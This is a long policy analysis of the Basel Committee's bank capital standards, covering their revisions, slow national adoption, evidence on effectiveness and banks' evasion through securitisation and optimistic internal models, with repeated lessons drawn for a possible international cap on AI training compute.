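Until 2009 the committee had members from 13 countries, the original twelve and Spain. The financial crisis made such a small membership hard to defend. The Group of 20 (G20), which includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, had replaced the G10 as the main forum for responding to the crisis, and its leaders wanted the bodies that set financial standards to admit more countries. In two rounds that year the committee invited Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. This brought the number of jurisdictions to 27, and the EU later became the 28th.

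New members gained a say in the standards and took on the duty to implement them. The timing helped because the enlarged committee could negotiate Basel III from the start instead of asking newcomers to accept a finished text. However, consensus is harder to reach among 28 than among 12. The charter limits further growth by basing admission on how important a country's banks are to international financial stability.

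Most of the countries that use the Basel standards still don't have their own seats on the committee. The committee consults them through a standing group and regional associations of supervisors, and helps to train their supervisory staff through an institute it supports in Basel. Some of these countries had little choice about adopting the standards once they joined the EU. Poland, for example, doesn't have its own seat. In *International organizations*, its supervisor, the KNF, describes the committee's guidelines as not legally binding, but Polish banks must follow most of their content because it is included in the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. Only eight of the EU's 27 states have their own seats, so the regulation applies Basel standards in 19 states that do not.

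The Basel Committee's founding members negotiated Basel I before they admitted other countries, and that sequence would be difficult to copy for compute. China was outside the committee for its first 35 years. It has about a tenth of the world's recent AI compute and several of the leading open models, so a compute committee would have to include it from the first meeting. Otherwise, the other members would have little reason to limit their own compute growth.

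### The last part of Basel III in the United States

The committee completed Basel III in December 2017 and set January 2022 as the starting date, then postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The final part, which bankers call the "Basel III endgame", mainly limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Nine years after the agreement, it is the best test of how well members keep their promise to implement on time.

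The American agencies issued their proposal on 27 July 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), it would have covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets and raised the capital requirements of the affected holding companies by an estimated 16%. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by four votes to two and the FDIC's by three to two. Michelle Bowman voted against it at the Federal Reserve and Travis Hill at the FDIC.

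Banks campaigned publicly against the proposal and prepared to fight it in court. Their trade groups ran television advertisements warning that mortgages and small-business loans would become more expensive. In September 2023 they also told the agencies in a letter that the proposal broke the Administrative Procedure Act because it relied on data the public could not see. The agencies extended the comment period, and the Federal Reserve began to collect more data from the banks. Opposition came from well beyond Wall Street. Representative Andy Barr, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on banks, later said that critics had come from both parties, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the main bankers' lobby.

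In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a softer version, which would have raised capital requirements by 9% for the largest banks, but the agencies never formally proposed it. Donald Trump won the presidential election two months later and made Bowman the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, while Hill took over the FDIC. Both had voted against the original proposal, which their agencies were now supposed to replace.

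In March 2026 the agencies formally withdrew the 2023 proposals (Xu, 2026, *Regulators' Basel Pitch May Bring Banks Capital Relief*) and issued three new ones. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records the official reasoning that parts of the rules might need recalibrating almost two decades after the crisis. One proposal would implement the rest of Basel III for the largest banks, another would change the rules for ordinary lending at most other banks, and the third would revise the surcharge for the banks whose failure would do the most harm.

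The package would cut capital requirements for the largest banks by 2.4% overall, according to The Real Estate Roundtable's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026). Banks with assets below $100 billion would get a larger cut of 7.1%, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investor newsletter. The proposal is stricter than Basel in at least one respect, because it would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, which Basel still allows for many loans, according to regalert.today's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026).

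The 2023 version would have raised capital by 16% and the 2026 version would lower it by 2.4%, though both set out to implement the same Basel agreement. The estimates cover somewhat different groups of banks, and the 2026 figure includes changes to an American surcharge that the 2017 agreement did not address, so the gap overstates how much freedom the Basel text leaves. Still, a national authority can evidently reverse the direction of a change in capital and describe both results as Basel III. A cap on training compute would be a simpler number and harder to change in this way. National authorities would instead have room to adjust how compute is counted, for example by choosing whether fine-tuning and synthetic data count towards the total.

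Lobbying continued while the agencies worked on the new version. In December 2025, nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the agencies, asking for rules that would protect banks' safety without unnecessarily restricting credit. According to The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby for property companies, Senator Jerry Moran led a letter about banks that sell protection against swings in commodity prices.

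By late 2026 the American rule was close to completion. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). In her prepared testimony, she called the final step long overdue, more than ten years after agreement on the core standards (quoted in Yicai, 2026, *美联储鲍曼即将敲定巴塞尔监管方案*). The Federal Reserve has scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to the official notice that Gayed cites. The March proposal gave no effective date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*) reported that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to prepare.

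### How the delay spread

The EU and the UK had planned to start in January 2025. Both changed their timetables while they waited for Washington.

| Authority | First planned start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | January 2022 | Moved to January 2023 |
| EU | January 2025 | Most rules started on time; in 2024 and 2025 the Commission moved the market risk rules to 2026 and then 2027 |
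| UK | January 2025 | The regulator moved the start to July 2025, then January 2026, then January 2027 |
| United States | July 2025 | Agencies withdrew the proposal; the replacement named no start date |

When European lawmakers revised the Capital Requirements Regulation in 2024, they let the Commission postpone the market risk rules for up to two years if other major jurisdictions departed from the agreed standard or its timetable. The Commission used this power twice because large European banks compete with American ones in trading. It did not need a new law, although the Parliament and the Council could have objected.

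The UK had left the EU by then, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, could write most of the new rules itself. When it announced the third postponement in January 2025, it said it wanted more clarity about American plans. In July 2025 it also proposed to delay the rules on banks' own models of market risk until January 2028.

Canada began to apply the final rules in 2023 without waiting for others, and Japan's largest banks followed in 2024. But Canada found it hard to keep tightening alone, and in February 2025 its regulator stopped raising the floor on modelled requirements until further notice.

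Delay would do more harm under a compute cap than it does in banking, so legislators would have good reason to ask for a clause like the European one, which suspends the rule if a major competitor fails to adopt it. If several countries had such clauses, the United States or China could trigger a suspension almost everywhere by withdrawing a single proposal.

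## How have the standards been revised, and how long did it take?

The Basel Committee has made five large revisions to the capital rules it agreed in 1988. It agreed each revision between six months and five years after publishing the first draft, and the first countries took at least two more years to apply it.

| Revision | First draft | Agreed text | Time to agree | In force nationally | Time from text to force |
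|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk amendment | April 1993 | January 1996 | 2.8 years | US: January 1998 | 2 years |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | 5 years | EU: January 2007; US (largest banks): April 2008 | 2.6 to 3.8 years |
| Repairs to Basel II | January 2009 | July 2009 | 6 months | EU: December 2011; US: January 2013 | 2.5 to 3.5 years |
| Basel III | December 2009 | December 2010 | 1 year | Several members: January 2013; EU and US: January 2014 | 2 to 3 years |
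| Completion of Basel III | December 2014 | December 2017 | 3 years | Canada: 2023; EU: January 2025, in part; US: not yet | 5 to 7 years; US 9 so far |

These figures exclude the work before the first draft. The BIS says Basel II took almost six years to prepare. The two quickest agreements came after the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 leaders were pressing for results, but the crisis did little to speed up national lawmaking.

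### The 1996 amendment lets banks use their own models

Basel I dealt with the risk that borrowers would not repay. By the early 1990s large banks were also trading heavily in bonds, currencies and derivatives, and in April 1993 the committee proposed fixed formulas for the losses they might suffer on these positions. Banks objected that their own models measured the risk better, because the models accounted for how a loss on one position often comes with a gain on another. The committee gave way in 1995, and in January 1996 it issued an amendment that allowed banks, for the first time, to use internal models to calculate part of their capital requirement.

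These models estimate value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. The committee required banks to use at least a year of price data to estimate a ten-day loss that they would exceed only 1% of the time. The bank then multiplied its average result by at least three, so an average value-at-risk of 10 meant holding at least 30 of capital.

Supervisors also compared the models' estimates with actual losses. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a sound model's one-day estimate two or three times. If they exceeded it ten times or more, the multiplier rose to four, and the bank in the example needed capital of 40. Regulators could do something similar with AI developers by comparing the compute a developer forecast for a training run with the compute it used, and requiring a wider safety margin from developers whose forecasts were too low.

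### Basel II extends the models to loans

Basel I set the same 8% requirement for every company loan, and the committee designed Basel II to bring requirements closer to the actual risk. Banks on its standardised approach used the grades of credit rating agencies, so that a loan to a company with a top rating had a weight of 20% and a loan to one with a very poor rating 150%. Banks with their supervisor's permission could use their own estimates instead, in a formula that the committee supplied:

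capital = loan × LGD × (D − PD) × m

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. D, which the formula derives from PD, is the share of similar borrowers that would default in the worst year in a thousand. The bank subtracts PD because its provisions should already cover ordinary losses. The last term, m, raises the requirement for longer loans.

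For a loan of 100 to a large company with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and two and a half years to run, D is about 14% and m is 1.26, so the bank needs 100 × 0.45 × (0.14 − 0.01) × 1.26, or about 7.4 of capital. With a PD of 0.1% it would need only 2.4, and with a PD of 5% it would need 12. Under the simpler version of this approach, the bank estimated PD and the committee fixed the LGD for most company loans at 45%. Under the advanced version, the bank estimated both.

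A bank's own estimate could therefore reduce its requirement for a company loan by more than two-thirds. Basel II included two further "pillars" to balance this freedom. Supervisors had to review how each bank assessed its own capital needs and could demand more, and banks had to publish information about their risks so that investors could judge them. Basel II also added a capital requirement for operational risk.

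### The 2009 repairs and Basel III

Banks entered the financial crisis with too much debt and too few assets they could quickly turn into cash. Their trading models also relied on prices from several calm years. The committee's July 2009 package, informally known as "Basel 2.5", required banks to calculate value-at-risk a second time, using data from a year of severe losses, and add the result to the ordinary figure. With both figures multiplied by three, an ordinary figure of 10 and a stressed figure of 25 would raise the requirement from 30 to 105. The package also raised the requirements for complex securitisations, especially those built from other securitisations. The committee expected market risk requirements at large international banks to rise three- to fourfold on average.

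Basel III changed the rules for the whole bank. The governors and heads of supervision agreed on the design in July 2010 and on the main numbers that September, and the committee issued the text in December. Basel III kept the 8% total but required much more of it to be common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits), which absorbs losses first. The old rules had in effect required common equity of only 2% of risk-weighted assets. The table applies the new requirements to the bank from the Basel I example, which has 400 of assets and 170 of risk-weighted assets, assuming the weights stay the same.

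| Basel III requirement | Level | Amount the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum common equity | 4.5% of risk-weighted assets | 7.65 |
| Minimum Tier 1 | 6% of risk-weighted assets | 10.2 |
| Minimum total capital | 8% of risk-weighted assets | 13.6 |
| Capital conservation buffer, in common equity | 2.5% of risk-weighted assets | 4.25 |
| Leverage ratio, in Tier 1 | 3% of all assets and off-balance-sheet exposures | 12 |

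The conservation buffer raises the common equity a bank should normally hold to 7%. A bank that falls into the buffer can keep operating, but it has to limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Just below 7%, it must retain 40% of its earnings, and below 5.125%, it must retain all of them. The committee wanted banks to build up capital in good years so that they could absorb losses in bad years without falling below the minimum.

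The leverage ratio ignores risk weights. The bank in the table needs 12 of Tier 1 capital to meet it, more than the 10.2 it needs for the risk-weighted minimum, because it holds so many assets with low risk weights. The committee had rejected Volcker's unweighted ratio in 1984, but it now adopted one as a backstop because a bank cannot reduce its total assets by underestimating their risks.

Basel III also introduced two liquidity rules. One requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. In 2011 the committee added a capital surcharge for the most systemically important banks.

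### The 72.5% floor

Risk weights still depended heavily on banks' own models. According to BIS, many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the crisis, and the committee's studies later found a worrying amount of variation in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets. In response, the 2017 reforms barred models for some kinds of risk and limited how much a bank could gain from them elsewhere.

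The limit is called the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with both its approved models and the standardised approaches, then uses the modelled figure or 72.5% of the standardised one, whichever is higher. Suppose the standardised approaches give 100 and the bank's models give 60. The bank must use 72.5. With an 8% capital requirement, it therefore needs 5.8 of capital instead of 4.8. In 2016 the committee had consulted on a floor between 60% and 90%, so the final figure was in the lower half of the range. The committee also gave banks five years to move from 50% to 72.5%.

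National adoption has been slow. The BIS reported that the governors and heads of supervision again called for full and consistent implementation "as soon as possible" in March 2026.

### How impact studies set the numbers

Before the committee sets an important number, it usually asks banks how the draft would affect them. National supervisors send participating banks a spreadsheet, and each bank calculates its requirement under the current rules and under the draft, using its actual loans and trades. The supervisors check the results and pass them to the committee, which combines them without identifying individual banks. The members can then negotiate using the same data, though it comes from banks that want low requirements.

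The committee decided in advance that Basel II should keep the total capital in the banking system roughly the same, with slightly lower requirements for banks that adopted the more advanced methods. More than 350 banks in over 40 countries took part in its third study, in 2002 and 2003. The results implied that the model-based approach would produce too little capital, so the committee multiplied risk-weighted assets for credit under that approach by 1.06. This 6% increase brought total capital to the committee's target but wasn't based on the riskiness of any particular loan.

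An American study in 2004 and 2005 showed how fragile this method was. The 26 participating banks calculated that their minimum capital requirements would fall by 15.5% in total, and half of them calculated a fall of 26% or more. The US agencies postponed their rule and added safeguards, including limits on how quickly requirements could fall.

The study for Basel III covered 263 banks in 23 jurisdictions, using data from the end of 2009. Basel III's tighter definition of common equity and its changes to risk-weighted assets reduced the large international banks' average common equity ratio from 11.1% to 5.7%. Those banks were €577 billion short of the new 7% level, compared with combined profits of €209 billion in 2009. Economists from central banks and international organisations estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would lower economic output by around 0.2% at the worst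 point of the transition. The committee also looked at how much banks had lost in earlier crises. These figures supported both the higher requirement and the long transition, with the last parts of the 2010 package not due until 2019.

A study can also lead the committee to soften a standard it has already agreed on. In January 2016 it issued new market risk rules that would have raised capital requirements for that risk by about 40% on average. It revised the rules in January 2019, before they had taken effect, and the estimated increase fell to about 22%.

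The committee still runs these estimates because banks' balance sheets change even when the text of the standards stays the same. Mok (2026), in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*, reported that the estimated rise in Tier 1 requirements for the world's most systemically important banks had reached 1.8%, the highest since 2023.

AI regulators could borrow this procedure fairly easily. Each large developer would confidentially report the runs it planned for the next two years, and the regulators would calculate how many of those runs each growth factor would forbid.

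### The countercyclical buffer

Most Basel numbers stay fixed until the members renegotiate them. The countercyclical buffer, introduced with Basel III, works differently. The committee agreed on a range and a procedure, and each national authority sets the rate for lending in its own country and reviews it at least once a quarter. Banks build up the buffer when credit is growing dangerously fast, and the authority releases it when losses arrive so that they can keep lending. The procedure has six steps:

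1. The authority divides all credit to households and companies by GDP. Suppose the result is 156%.
2. It compares this with the long-run trend, say 150%. The difference, called the credit-to-GDP gap, is 6 percentage points.
3. It converts the gap into a guide. At a gap of 2 points or less the guide is 0, at 10 points or more it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and in between it rises in a straight line. A gap of 6 points gives 1.25%.
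4. It decides on a rate, normally between 0 and 2.5%. The guide does not bind it, and it can also consider house prices, for example, but it should explain its decision.
5. It announces an increase up to 12 months in advance. A cut takes effect immediately.
6. Each bank averages the rates of the countries where it lends, weighted by how much of its capital requirement for private-sector credit comes from each.

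If a bank has 60% of these exposures at home, where the rate is 0%, and 40% in a country where the rate is 2%, its buffer is 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 2%, or 0.8%. If it has 170 of risk-weighted assets, it needs another 1.36 of common equity. A bank that falls short faces the same kind of limits on payouts as under the conservation buffer.

The last step depends on reciprocity, which means that the bank's home authority applies the second country's rate. This is necessary because the second country has no direct power over a foreign bank that lends across the border. Without reciprocity, foreign banks could undercut local ones whenever an authority raised its buffer, and the boom would continue, funded by foreign banks. Reciprocity is compulsory only up to 2.5%. If the second country chose 3%, the bank's home authority could count it as 2.5%, and the bank's buffer would be 1% instead of 1.2%.

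The pandemic was the first big test of the countercyclical capital buffer. The Bank of England cut the UK buffer rate to zero on 11 March 2020, and other authorities followed within days.

| Authority | Rate at the start of 2020 | Rate after the cuts in spring 2020 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1%, due to rise to 2% | 0% | 1% in December 2022, 2% in July 2023 |
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% | 1% in September 2022, 2% in June 2023 |
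| Norway | 2.5% | 1% | Back to 2.5% by March 2023 |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1% | 0.5% in October 2024 |
| France | 0.25%, due to rise to 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% in April 2023, 1% in January 2024 |
| Germany | 0%, due to rise to 0.25% | 0% | 0.75% in February 2023 |
| United States | 0% | 0% | None |

The guide was of little help in 2020 because GDP collapsed, which made the ratio of credit to GDP jump. Many authorities would have had to raise the buffer in the middle of a recession if they had followed the guide mechanically. They ignored it, as the rules allow. A bigger problem was that most members had a rate of zero when the pandemic began, so they had no buffer to release. Several authorities have since adopted a positive rate for ordinary times, including the UK with 2%, and the Basel Committee supported this as an option in 2022. The Federal Reserve has never raised its rate above zero.

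The countercyclical capital buffer is the best precedent in banking for a compute limit that regulators reset routinely, but two of its features would suit AI poorly. Regulators can lower it overnight but need up to a year to raise it, whereas AI regulators would most urgently need to tighten quickly. Reciprocity also depends on where the borrower is, so a bank from a strict country faces no extra requirement on loans in a lax one. That makes sense for a local credit boom, but an AI developer could train its model in a lax country and use it everywhere, so the strict country's cap would have to apply to the company's training abroad.

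The committee has also promised to periodically update the sudden interest rate changes that banks use to test their loans and deposits. It set these in 2016 with data that ended in 2015. It first updated them in July 2024, according to Finextra's *Basel Committee approves disclosure framework and capital standard for banks cryptoasset exposures*. Even a small correction can take years to reach banks. In June 2025 the committee proposed to clarify how rental income from investment properties counts towards operational risk. It issued the final wording in March 2026, and members have until April 2029 to apply it, Regulation Tomorrow reported.

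### The cryptoasset standard

The committee has also set a standard for a fast-moving technology, cryptoassets such as bitcoin. It published a first draft in June 2021 and a second a year later, and agreed on the standard in December 2022, a month after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Members were supposed to apply it from January 2025.

The standard divides cryptoassets into two groups. Group 1 contains digital versions of ordinary assets such as bonds, and stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) that meet strict conditions. These get roughly the same treatment as the assets behind them. Everything else falls into Group 2. The riskiest Group 2 assets have a risk weight of 1,250%, so under the 8% minimum capital requirement, a bank holding $100 of them needs $100 of capital. A bank's total Group 2 holdings should normally stay below 1% of its Tier 1 capital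 and may never exceed 2%. Banks must keep checking which group an asset belongs to (Basel Committee, 2024).

The Basel Committee began changing the standard before it took effect. Its *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) clarified which stablecoins qualify for the better treatment, with a new start date of 1 January 2026. The larger dispute was over permissionless blockchains, shared ledgers such as Ethereum that anyone can help run. The standard kept tokens on these ledgers out of Group 1, although most stablecoins use them. Banking and crypto associations complained repeatedly in 2025 that this treated stablecoins like the riskiest cryptocurrencies, according to Ledger Insights' *Basel Committee confirms expedited review of crypto rules*. By then stablecoins had grown quickly, and the United States had passed a law to encourage them.

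The United States and the United Kingdom declined to apply the standard as written. Hong Kong implemented it on 1 January 2026, while Singapore postponed its rules until at least 2027. In November 2025, six weeks before the start date, the Basel Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of the text, citing recent developments in the crypto market.

Members that are important enough can therefore force a revision by refusing to apply a standard. The committee's rules didn't give the United States or the United Kingdom a veto over a finished standard, but a crypto rule that neither applied would have covered much less of the world's banking. A compute limit would be even more vulnerable to such refusals, because the United States alone has most of the hardware.

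The review has moved slowly, although the committee meant to expedite it. Members discussed its progress in February 2026, and the governors and heads of supervision endorsed it in March. After its May meeting, the Basel Committee (2026) promised an update later in the year. The committee discussed the subject again in Indonesia on 28 and 29 September but announced no concrete changes (Alves, 2026, *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas*).

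## Did the capital standards work, and how were they evaded?

Large banks held more capital after Basel I and again after Basel III. The rules' share of that rise is harder to establish, because investors were also pressing weak banks to hold more capital. Banks also found ways to lower their requirements without lowering their risks, first by moving loans off their balance sheets and later through the models that Basel II let them use.

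### Capital levels after Basel I

Before the committee began to replace Basel I, it asked a working group to find out what the accord had done. The group reviewed more than 130 research papers. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reports that the average capital ratio of major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Ratios rose most in countries whose banks had started near or below 8%.

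The working group also had figures for 12 countries over eight years, or 96 cases. Capital rose in 88 of them, and risk-weighted assets rose in 73. So banks mostly kept growing and added capital faster than they added risk-weighted assets.

Researchers tested whether the rule mattered by comparing banks close to their minimum with banks well above it. Among 94 British banks between 1989 and 1995, those near the minimum raised their capital ratios by 0.44 percentage points more per quarter than the others. In the United States, undercapitalised banks raised theirs by 2 to 8 percentage points a year more than well-capitalised ones between 1991 and 1993, when a new law required supervisors to intervene once a bank's ratio fell below certain levels. A Swiss study found a very small effect in the same direction.

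None of these studies had a comparison group of banks without capital rules, and investors would push a weak bank to rebuild its capital even without the rules. Jackson and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody has proved that the rules raised capital. They suggest that a clear common standard helped investors see which banks were weak, which would be an indirect effect of Basel I.

Enforcement seems to have mattered too. Before 1981, American supervisors had only informal capital targets for each bank. Studies of that period disagree about whether the targets had any effect, and the one that found a strong effect may have measured the effect of interest rate ceilings instead.

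### Did Basel I cut lending?

The United States went into recession in 1990, while its banks were preparing for the new minimum. Lending weakened, and some economists blamed the capital rules. But a recession itself lowers demand for loans and causes losses that reduce banks' capital, so capital and lending can fall together without any capital rule.

Some studies in the 1999 review handle this problem much better than others. Hall (1993) found that American banks with lower capital ratios had slower loan growth in 1990 and 1991, but used no data from before Basel I and did not adjust for differences in local demand. Berger and Udell (1994) adjusted for local demand and used data from 1979 to 1992. Only three of the six kinds of lending they examined fit the view that capital pressure caused the slowdown. Growth in commercial property lending fell more at banks with high capital ratios than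 at those with low ones.

Peek and Rosengren (1997) tested how bank capital affects lending by studying Japanese banks in the United States, where demand for loans had little to do with share prices in Tokyo. These banks relied heavily on unrealised share gains for their Tier 2 capital. When the Tokyo stock market fell, the gains shrank from 93% of Tier 2 in 1988 to 40% by 1992. The banks' American branches and subsidiaries lent less when the parent bank's capital ratio was weaker. The decline in Japanese lending for commercial property in California, New York and Illinois also contributed to a fall in construction there.

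This is good evidence that a shortage of capital reduces lending. It is weaker evidence that the rule itself does, since a bank that has lost so much money may retreat from foreign markets even without the rule. American banks also faced a US leverage requirement that did not weight assets by risk, and in the early 1990s it may have constrained them more than Basel I did.

Borrowers who depended on banks felt the effects most. Hancock and Wilcox (1998) found that when small American banks lost capital, large banks replaced only part of the lending to businesses. Researchers had much more trouble finding an effect on the whole economy. One study estimated that reduced lending between 1990 and 1993 lowered Japan's output only slightly, although other studies of Japan found larger effects.

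### Capital levels after Basel III

Capital ratios rose much more after 2010. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) shows that the average common equity ratio of the banks it follows rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. The average leverage ratio rose from about 3.5% to 6.5%. Most of the improvement came from more capital, and a smaller part from cuts in assets or risk weights.

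To separate the effect of Basel III from the general trend, the committee recorded each bank's common equity ratio when its national authority first proposed the new rules. Banks with lower ratios needed larger increases, so they should have improved more if the rules were responsible, and they did. For each percentage point by which a bank's ratio was lower at the start, it rose by an extra 0.18 percentage points over the next five years. The price of insurance against the bank's default also fell by an extra 0.07 percentage points.

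The 0.18 points are a small part of an average rise of about six points. Some of the rest may also be due to Basel III, because strong banks had reasons to stay well above the new minimum, but this method cannot measure that effect. Weak banks might also have caught up without new rules. Japan provides a partial check, because Basel III applied only to its internationally active banks, and they increased their common equity ratios by more than the other banks did. For the leverage ratio, the committee found no sign that banks with low ratios improved faster than the rest.

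The Basel Committee's evaluation found no robust evidence that Basel III held back lending, and only some indication that loans grew more slowly at banks with weak ratios. Banks' costs of debt and equity fell, and fell more at banks that had started with less capital. However, nearly all of the data come from the years up to 2019, when interest rates were low and most economies were growing. The committee was also evaluating its own work.

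The pandemic was a harder test, and banks came through it well. But governments were supporting borrowers on a huge scale, which is partly why the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* calls the evidence from that period not very conclusive. It found some indications that temporary cuts in capital requirements had supported lending.

### Evasion under Basel I

Basel I gave every company loan a risk weight of 100%. Suppose a bank can lend 100 to a very safe company and earn 0.9 a year after funding costs and expected losses, or lend 100 to a riskier one and earn 1.5. Either loan requires 8 of capital, so the safe loan returns about 11% on that capital and the riskier one about 19%. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer the riskier loan. Jackson and colleagues call choosing loans this way "cherry-picking" and describe it as the oldest form of capital arbitrage.

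A bank could go further by removing safe loans from its balance sheet while keeping most of their risk. In a securitisation, it sold the loans to a separate company set up for the purpose, which paid for them by selling bonds to investors. To make the bonds attractive, the bank promised to cover the first losses on the loans. If it sold $100 of safe loans and promised to cover the first $3 of losses, it had to hold $3 of capital against the promise instead of $8 against the loans. Losses on safe loans would rarely exceed $3, so investors took on very little of the risk.

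Other arrangements lowered the requirement even more. The table shows the requirement for the same 100 of loans under each one, using the American version of the rules.

| Arrangement | Capital required |
|---|---|
| The bank keeps the loans | 8 |
| The bank sells the loans and covers the first 3 of losses | 3 |
| The separate company makes the loans itself, and the bank covers the first 3 of losses | 0.24 |
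| The bank gives no formal guarantee, but investors get their money back early if the loans go bad | As low as 0 |

In the third row, the bank never owned the loans, so its promise counted as an ordinary guarantee and required capital of 8% of 3. The bank's exposure was about the same as in the second row.

By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had more than $200 billion of securities backed by loans outstanding, not counting mortgages. That was about a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, and at several of them it approached half. In Europe, new issues of these securities by banks and other companies grew from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997. Not all of this was evasion, because banks also securitise loans to borrow more cheaply or to spread their sources of funding. But the figures also leave out evasion through cherry-picking and private deals.

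Banks could also lower their capital requirements by moving assets between categories. A 13-month loan to a bank outside the OECD had a risk weight of 100%, while an 11-month loan had a weight of 20%. Banks did lend to non-OECD countries at shorter terms than to equally rated countries where short loans got no such discount. The 1996 amendment on market risk added a boundary between loans that a bank meant to keep and assets that it meant to trade. Lending 100 to a top-rated company for three months required 8 of capital. If the bank instead held the company's three-month debt securities in its trading account, the capital required for the company's own risk could be as low as 0.25. Which treatment applied depended largely on the bank's stated intentions, which the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* later called "difficult to police".

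It is less clear whether all this made banks riskier overall. The accord also encouraged them to move into assets with low risk weights, and two studies that tried to measure total risk from share prices could not separate the effect of the rules from other influences. The working group was more confident that the reported ratios were becoming less meaningful at some of the largest banks. A bank that had sold its best loans could report a higher ratio even though the loans it kept were worse.

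### Evasion under Basel II

Basel II was supposed to close this gap by basing requirements on banks' own estimates of default risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the way Germany introduced the system to test whether banks estimated honestly.

Of the 1,603 German banks studied, only 45 adopted the model-based approach, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so during that period the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others with fixed standard weights. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups. If the banks estimated honestly, the estimates should have been about equally accurate for both.

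The table compares the two groups of loans at the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Standard weights | Weights from the bank's models |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight, using the model formula for both | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Where the estimate determined the capital requirement, it was too low in all five years, but elsewhere it was about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The recession hit both groups, so it could not explain the difference. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their estimates indicated.

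The averages could still mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, one using its model to set capital and the other still using standard weights. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, and the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical unsecured loan of 100, correcting the estimate would raise the capital requirement from 5.2 to around 6.

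The banks' errors were largest where they saved the most capital, which was on borrowers with a very low probability of default. For these borrowers, a small change in the estimated probability makes the most difference in the Basel formula.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100 using the estimate | Capital per 100 using actual defaults |
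|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. Banks with little capital also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalized banks did for the same company in the same year.

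There is a more innocent explanation for part of this. When several banks compete for a customer, the one with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and is likely to win the loan. Its low estimate then enters the data, and the more cautious estimates of the losing banks do not. This may well have happened, but it does not explain why the banks charged higher interest rates on the same loans. (The researchers had to infer those rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.)

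Outright falsification does not seem to have been common. When a bank moved existing loans to the model-based approach, its estimates for them did not change significantly. The problem was concentrated in loans that banks made after the reform. For these, staff could leave unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of the model without changing any approved figure. This would have been hard for supervisors to notice because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

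The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the standard weights. The rule was meant to make the financial system safer, but it helped the largest banks grow while holding less capital than regulators intended.

Banks in other countries disagreed about risk too. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large international banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. If a bank with typical estimates reported a capital ratio of 10%, an outlier with the same capital and loans could report anything from 8% to 12%. Most banks fell within a narrower range.

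The 2013 exercise did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it cannot show which banks were too optimistic. The committee also examined data from more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned, as Basel II intended. But an investor comparing two banks' capital ratios could not tell how much of the difference came from their assets and how much from their models.

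### Northern Rock

A bank can also fail from a risk its models don't measure, even if they are right about the risk they do measure. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had grown quickly by borrowing from financial markets and selling securitised mortgages. By mid-2007 ordinary savers supplied only about a quarter of its funding.

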